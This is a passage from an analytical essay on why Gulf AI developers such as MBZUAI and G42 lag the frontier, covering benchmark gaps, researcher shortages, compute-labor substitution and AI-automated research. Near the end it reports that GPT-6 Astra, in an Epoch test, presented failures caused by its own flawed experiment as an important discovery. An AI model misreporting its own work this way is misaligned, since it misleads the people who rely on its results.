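The gap to the frontier is larger than this, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models by November 2026. The comparison also leaves out Kimi K3, one of the two models MBZUAI used as teachers.

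MBZUAI's K2-Horizon was 12 to 15 months behind the leading models on two tests. It scored 32 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 (about 25) and Gemini 3 Pro that November (about 37). Its result on CritPt was close to Gemini 3 Pro's 9 percent. The lag looks shorter on a test of command-line work, perhaps nine months, though the leading models of early 2026 took a slightly different version of that test.

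K2 Think V2 was about as far behind the frontier in January 2026. Its 9.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam roughly equaled the score of OpenAI's o1, released 13 months earlier. If this one test is a fair guide, MBZUAI improved about as fast as the frontier during 2026, so the gap did not narrow.

Some of this lag is common to all open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the best open-weight model on December 3, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by the same calculation.

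By these measures, MBZUAI's choice to publish its weights cannot explain most of its lag of about a year. Chinese laboratories also publish their weights and face much stricter American chip controls, yet they are three or four months behind. Something else is holding the Gulf developers back, probably a shortage of experienced researchers.

All these figures may also somewhat understate how far open models are behind the frontier, because most of the tests are public and developers can prepare for them, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. If K2-Horizon follows the same pattern, it is more than a year behind the frontier on tasks its developers have never seen.

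## Whether money and energy can make up for a shortage of researchers

The UAE and Saudi Arabia together have about 3 percent as many AI researchers and inventors as the United States. Either state could hire more at a price it could afford, but there is little evidence that extra chips can replace the researchers it fails to attract. AI systems that do research may eventually ease the shortage, though so far they have mostly helped the American companies that own the best systems.

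### AI researchers in the Gulf

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts people who have published AI research or released models and data, but it leaves out China. The migration column below is the report's monthly average multiplied by 12, and the Saudi per-person figure assumes 35 million residents.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 residents | Share with a doctorate | Net gain from migration, 2025 |
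|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 42% | 312 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | 51% | 62 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | 41% | 1 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | 36% | −31 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | about 10 | 39% | 37 |
| UAE | 3,090 | 28 | 33% | 31 |

The UAE isn't short of AI talent for its size, since it has slightly more per resident than France. But a frontier laboratory needs roughly the same number of skilled people whether its country has 11 million residents or 340 million.

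The small gain from migration is surprising, because the UAE has a reputation for attracting talent. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reports a net inflow in 2025 of 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members, second only to Luxembourg and well above the American rate of 1.22. LinkedIn's measure is wider and probably includes many people who apply AI in banks and ministries. It is also relative to membership, and the United States has more than 200 million LinkedIn members, so its lower rate still amounts to over 24,000 people. The UAE seems very good at attracting people who use AI but only fairly good at attracting people who invent it. All these figures predate the war with Iran, which has probably made recruitment harder.

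Wider definitions of AI talent give much larger numbers. Gulf Today's *UAE among top 20 countries attracting AI talent globally* (2025) gives the UAE 0.7 percent of the world's AI talent and Saudi Arabia 0.4 percent, against 32.6 percent for the United States and 24.4 percent for mainland China. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia, UAE enter global AI talent top 20*, the index behind those shares is based on an assumed world total of 3 million people. That would mean 21,000 in the UAE and 12,000 in Saudi Arabia, few of whom can have helped to train a large model.

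Many of the region's specialists come from abroad. Analytics Insight's *UAE & Saudi Arabia Surpass Italy and Russia* puts the foreign share of Saudi AI professionals at 65 percent, though this is hard to check. The foreign share in the UAE is very likely higher, since nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners.

TII had 1,619 employees in September 2025, only 2 percent more than a year earlier, according to Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Technology Innovation?*. Most of them don't work on language models, because the institute also covers subjects such as cryptography and robotics. Its main paper on the Falcon models names only 14 people. Three of them left in 2023, the year Falcon 180B came out, to found Adaptive ML, a start-up based in Paris and New York. A large institute can therefore depend on a few people for its best-known work and lose several of them at once.

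MBZUAI is the main local source of new researchers. AI in Arabia reports that the university has more than 500 postgraduates, which suggests that perhaps 150 to 250 finish each year. It is unclear how many stay in the country or join a laboratory that trains large models.

OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left that summer. The UAE has about as many AI authors and inventors in the whole country. OpenAI's total includes sales and office staff, but Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models also lists more than 3,000 contributors.

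### What experienced researchers supply

A developer can afford only a few full-size training runs, so its researchers have to use small experiments to predict what will work in a large one. Some ideas improve small models but have no effect on large ones, or make their training unstable. Researchers who have seen this happen several times know which small-scale results to trust.

That judgment saves a great deal of compute. Suppose a laboratory needs 10²⁶ FLOP for its final run and has another 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments. A team that can rely on tests at a thousandth of full size can run 1,000 of them. A team that doesn't know how to interpret such small tests, and so needs tests at a tenth of full size, can run only ten. It would need a hundred times as much compute for experiments to try as many ideas as the first team.

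Experienced researchers also know what has failed. Published papers mostly describe methods that worked, and the leading companies now publish little even about those. When the evaluation group METR examined research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which would include a newcomer in Abu Dhabi.

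### How far compute can replace people

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research output Y, produced with compute K and labor L, is

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The number *a* is the weight on compute, and *r* determines how well the two inputs replace each other. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of researchers with enough chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result no matter how much of the other the laboratory buys.

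Take *a* = 0.5, keep labor at 1 and raise compute from 1 to 100. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and output is

(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)² = about 30

At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and output is

1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) = about 2

The last column of the table gives the compute that a laboratory with a tenth of a leader's researchers would need to match the leader's output.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Compute needed with a tenth of the researchers |
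|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2.8 times the leader's |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 times the leader's |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | No amount is enough |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited compute would only bring the smaller laboratory to a fifth of the leader's output.

A model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has an elasticity of 1 but gives labor slightly more weight, with software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model and explains that ideas are worth little until tested and that chips are wasted without good ideas to test. With these weights, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's researchers would need about 17 times its compute to match its software progress.

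No Gulf laboratory has anything like that much computing power. The 35,000 GB300s in G42's first license have less than a tenth of the computing power of OpenAI's site in Abilene, and OpenAI has other sites. In this formula, a laboratory with a tenth of the researchers and a tenth of the compute produces a tenth of the output at any elasticity. The optimistic case therefore requires both a high elasticity and a Gulf laboratory with several times as much research compute as the leaders. That would take most of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, and probably more by the time it was finished.

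Being small is less of a handicap if large research teams duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this by raising research effort to a power, λ, that is below 1 when teams duplicate work. If λ were 0.5, a tenth of the effort would produce nearly a third of the progress. A follower can also copy whatever the leaders publish. Both effects help it stay close to the frontier, though copying can't put it in the lead.

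### Two estimates that disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, the two are probably good substitutes.

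The baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that when salaries rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the companies increased research compute per employee by about 2.6 percent. On this estimate, chips can replace researchers quite well.

The alternative version measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, which gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that chips can't replace researchers at all.

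The two versions disagree because the largest models grew much faster than the price of computing fell. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment at a hundredth of the largest run then costs five times as much. If salaries have only doubled, compute has become cheaper relative to researchers, but useful experiments have become more expensive. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute over the decade, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes if the input is raw compute, but complements if the input is experiments.

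The alternative version fits AI research better in principle, because tests on tiny models become less informative about the largest models as those grow. But its data are worse, because Whitfill and Wu had only one press report on how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the real ratio changed a lot.

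Neither number applies well to a new laboratory in the Gulf, because the companies in the sample already had strong research teams and the model treats every employee as equally good. The baseline result may mean that a team of 500 experts can use more chips instead of hiring a 501st, which is much easier than using chips in place of the first 50.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot did with few chips

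The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have many skilled researchers to hire from but limited access to American chips, which is nearly the reverse of a Gulf laboratory's position. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had altered to meet the first US export controls. G42's first license covered more than 40 times as much computing power as DeepSeek used for V3's training cluster.

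These developers can be compared with the Emirati ones by estimating training compute as 6 × active weights × tokens.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Standing on release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About level with OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Falcon-H1 34B (TII, May 2025) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Level with open models about twice its size |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Among the best open-weight models |
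| K2-Horizon, largest model (MBZUAI, November 2026) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Roughly a year behind the frontier |

TII used slightly more pretraining compute than DeepSeek, five months later, and produced a much less capable model. The comparison is a little unfair, since TII designed its model to fit on a single GPU, and the compute figures leave out later training and failed experiments. Still, such a large difference in quality at similar compute counts against the first premise of the optimistic case, that frontier capability comes mainly from compute.

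DeepSeek then trained V3 to reason at length, and the result, DeepSeek-R1, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). DeepSeek's report on V3 lists only about 200 contributors. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the DeepSeek authors they traced had studied and worked only in China. A country can evidently produce such a team itself, but China has far more graduates to choose from than the Emirates do.

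Moonshot's Kimi K2 (unrelated to MBZUAI's similarly named models) is a good example of the value of experience. Its developers reported training it on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the model's error, partly because they had developed a method to prevent them. More than a year later, MBZUAI trained its largest K2-Horizon model on a similar amount of text and had to go back to an earlier saved copy 40 times.

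The Chinese cases suggest that a strong team with too few chips gets closer to the frontier than a small team with enough. Compute may still matter, since both companies remain a few months behind the best American models and their limited access to chips is a plausible reason.

### What money achieved at xAI and Meta

xAI is the best example for the optimists. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in 2024 it installed 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in 122 days. In February 2025 its Grok 3 model took first place on a popular ranking based on users' votes. A company with money and a great hurry had gone from nothing to the frontier in about two years.

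But xAI was never short of experienced people. Musk's 11 co-founders came mostly from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the company could recruit from all of them without asking anyone to leave California. At least half of the co-founders had left by early 2026. The company, now part of SpaceX, owns the largest AI data center in operation, yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

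Meta, already an established AI company, tried to buy a better team. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in spring 2025, it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It then recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received such offers.

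Money clearly persuaded people to join Meta, including some who had first said no, though at least two returned to OpenAI within weeks. The effect on Meta's models was slower. Meta already had experienced staff and one of the world's largest collections of GPUs, but about 17 months after the campaign began, it had neither of the top two models on Epoch's index. Meta may not be far behind, but this does suggest that a newly assembled group of star researchers needs more than a year to overtake teams that have worked together for longer.

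### What it would cost the Gulf to hire a team

A Gulf state could afford a similar campaign. Paying 100 researchers $10 million a year each for four years would cost $4 billion, a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will cost. MGX's paper profit on Anthropic would cover the $4 billion five times over.

Current salaries seem to be far lower. Entrepreneur's *UAE and Saudi Arabia Join Global Top 20 for AI Talent Density* gives the median pay of top AI scientists in Saudi Arabia as a tax-free $420,000 a year, with signing bonuses of up to $5 million at NEOM. That salary is worth roughly as much after tax as $750,000 in California. An American citizen would keep less of it, because the United States taxes its citizens on most of what they earn abroad. The offer is attractive for a university professor but far less than Meta was prepared to pay.

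Researchers also care about who they will work with and how many GPUs they will get. The Gulf could offer plenty of GPUs per person, which might appeal to someone who has to compete for them at a large company. Good colleagues are harder to offer until some have already moved there. The Gulf's recruiting is helped by a decline in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States, which Stanford HAI reports has fallen 89 percent since 2017.

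MBZUAI's model laboratory has partly avoided the shortage of researchers by opening offices in Silicon Valley and Paris. This makes sense because an Emirati institution that pays researchers in California, chooses what they train and keeps the weights is still the model's developer. The UAE gains fewer skilled residents this way but has a better chance of getting a good model.

G42 has also looked for a partner that has its own researchers. In October 2026, G42 and its portfolio company Analog signed memoranda of understanding with Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI scientists, founded the Paris company after leaving Meta. He thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and AMI Labs is building "world models", which learn from video and other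 sensor data to predict what will happen next.

A memorandum of this kind usually binds neither side to much, so it does not give G42 a research team. It could still be a shrewd bet, because nobody has a long lead in world models, whereas G42 would start years behind in language models. But language models have kept improving quickly since LeCun began predicting that they would stall, and a partnership with AMI would do little to help an Emirati laboratory catch up in that field. If Abu Dhabi wants a working team immediately, buying a smaller laboratory would be more direct.

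### Training compute, research compute and better methods

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gives unusually direct evidence on the first premise. It reports that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

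The GPUs in G42's first license could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 38 days, so the chips for a frontier-size training run are already within a Gulf laboratory's reach. But the largest Emirati and Saudi training runs have used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP or less. A laboratory that trained a larger model with the same methods would probably not match Anthropic's models.

Extra compute can make up for older methods, but it is expensive. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three to six each year, a laboratory one year behind needs three to six times as much compute as a leader to train an equally good model. A laboratory two years behind needs 9 to 36 times as much. Abu Dhabi might be able to pay for a one-year lag on a single model, but beyond that the cost soon becomes prohibitive.

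Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company needs compute to discover better algorithms as well as to train the final model. The first premise is too simple. Compute matters a great deal, but much of its value comes from experiments, which need researchers to choose and interpret them.

### AI systems that do the research

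The newest objection to all this is that human researchers will soon matter much less. If AI systems can design experiments, write the code and interpret the results, a Gulf state could buy chips and get both inputs at once. Whitfill and Wu express the idea as

research labor = human researchers + (quality of algorithms × compute for inference) ÷ compute needed per AI researcher

If AI researchers are as good as human ones, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute hardly matters to a newcomer, which can divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles the output.

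Evidence that AI is speeding up research has become much stronger. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and is 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

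Tadepalli accepts the speed-up but disputes AI's share of it. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will also give them more compute to test their extra ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor alone multiplies progress by about 1.5, while doubling both labor and research compute multiplies it by 2. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half. A Gulf state might take some comfort from this, because it can buy research compute. But Anthropic got its results by giving more compute to a large and experienced staff.

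AI also can't yet replace that staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work support the same conclusion. None of the six models Hong tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

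*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the previous round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with so small a token allowance that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably have spotted the mistake in minutes, but a laboratory without one might have spent a month of GPU time following it up.

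Epoch's work differs from training frontier models, and the scores are rising quickly, with the leading models averaging 65 percent in October. But a partly automated laboratory still needs people for whatever AI does badly, and that work can hold back the rest. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that if half of a researcher's time goes to necessary work other than programming, even instant coding can only double the output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also treats research tasks as complements, some of which only humans can do. While those tasks make up a large share of research, the laboratory with the best people will gain the most from automation.

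### Which models a Gulf laboratory could use

The models that a Gulf laboratory can rent are already useful for research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models rather than internal ones. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, and an American company could cut off a customer that began to look like a serious rival.

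The companies keep stronger models for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that public models alone could be read as showing no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that the acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. He also quotes AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's rough guess that the companies run their AI systems with 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. MGX's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI do not entitle it to the internal models or the methods behind them.

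A Gulf laboratory could avoid the problem of permission by downloading a leading Chinese open-weight model and running as many copies as its chips allow. If the model has 50 billion active weights and each copy writes 100 tokens a second, each copy needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second. If GB300s reach 5 percent of their nominal speed at this work, 10,000 of them can run about 125,000 copies at once.

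The other 25,000 GPUs in G42's license would then leave one GPU for every five AI researchers to run experiments on. With so many copies, compute for experiments and ideas worth testing would be scarce, rather than labor. Gulf money would matter most in this situation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments among the likely bottlenecks once AI does much of the research, along with human labor, compute for inference and training, and data.

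The leading companies would have the same opportunity, with better models and many more chips. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public ones, but they are further behind the leading companies' internal models, and a few months matter more when progress is faster. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a laboratory that stays one year behind it will be about twice as far behind in ability as it would have been at the earlier pace.

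A deliberate slowdown by the leading companies would change this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures of this kind but has reservations about Pachocki's proposal. A Gulf laboratory outside the arrangement could use the slowdown to catch up, with models it can already download and chips it already has. The American companies would be unlikely to accept that for long, and Washington could make further chip deliveries depend on the same limits.
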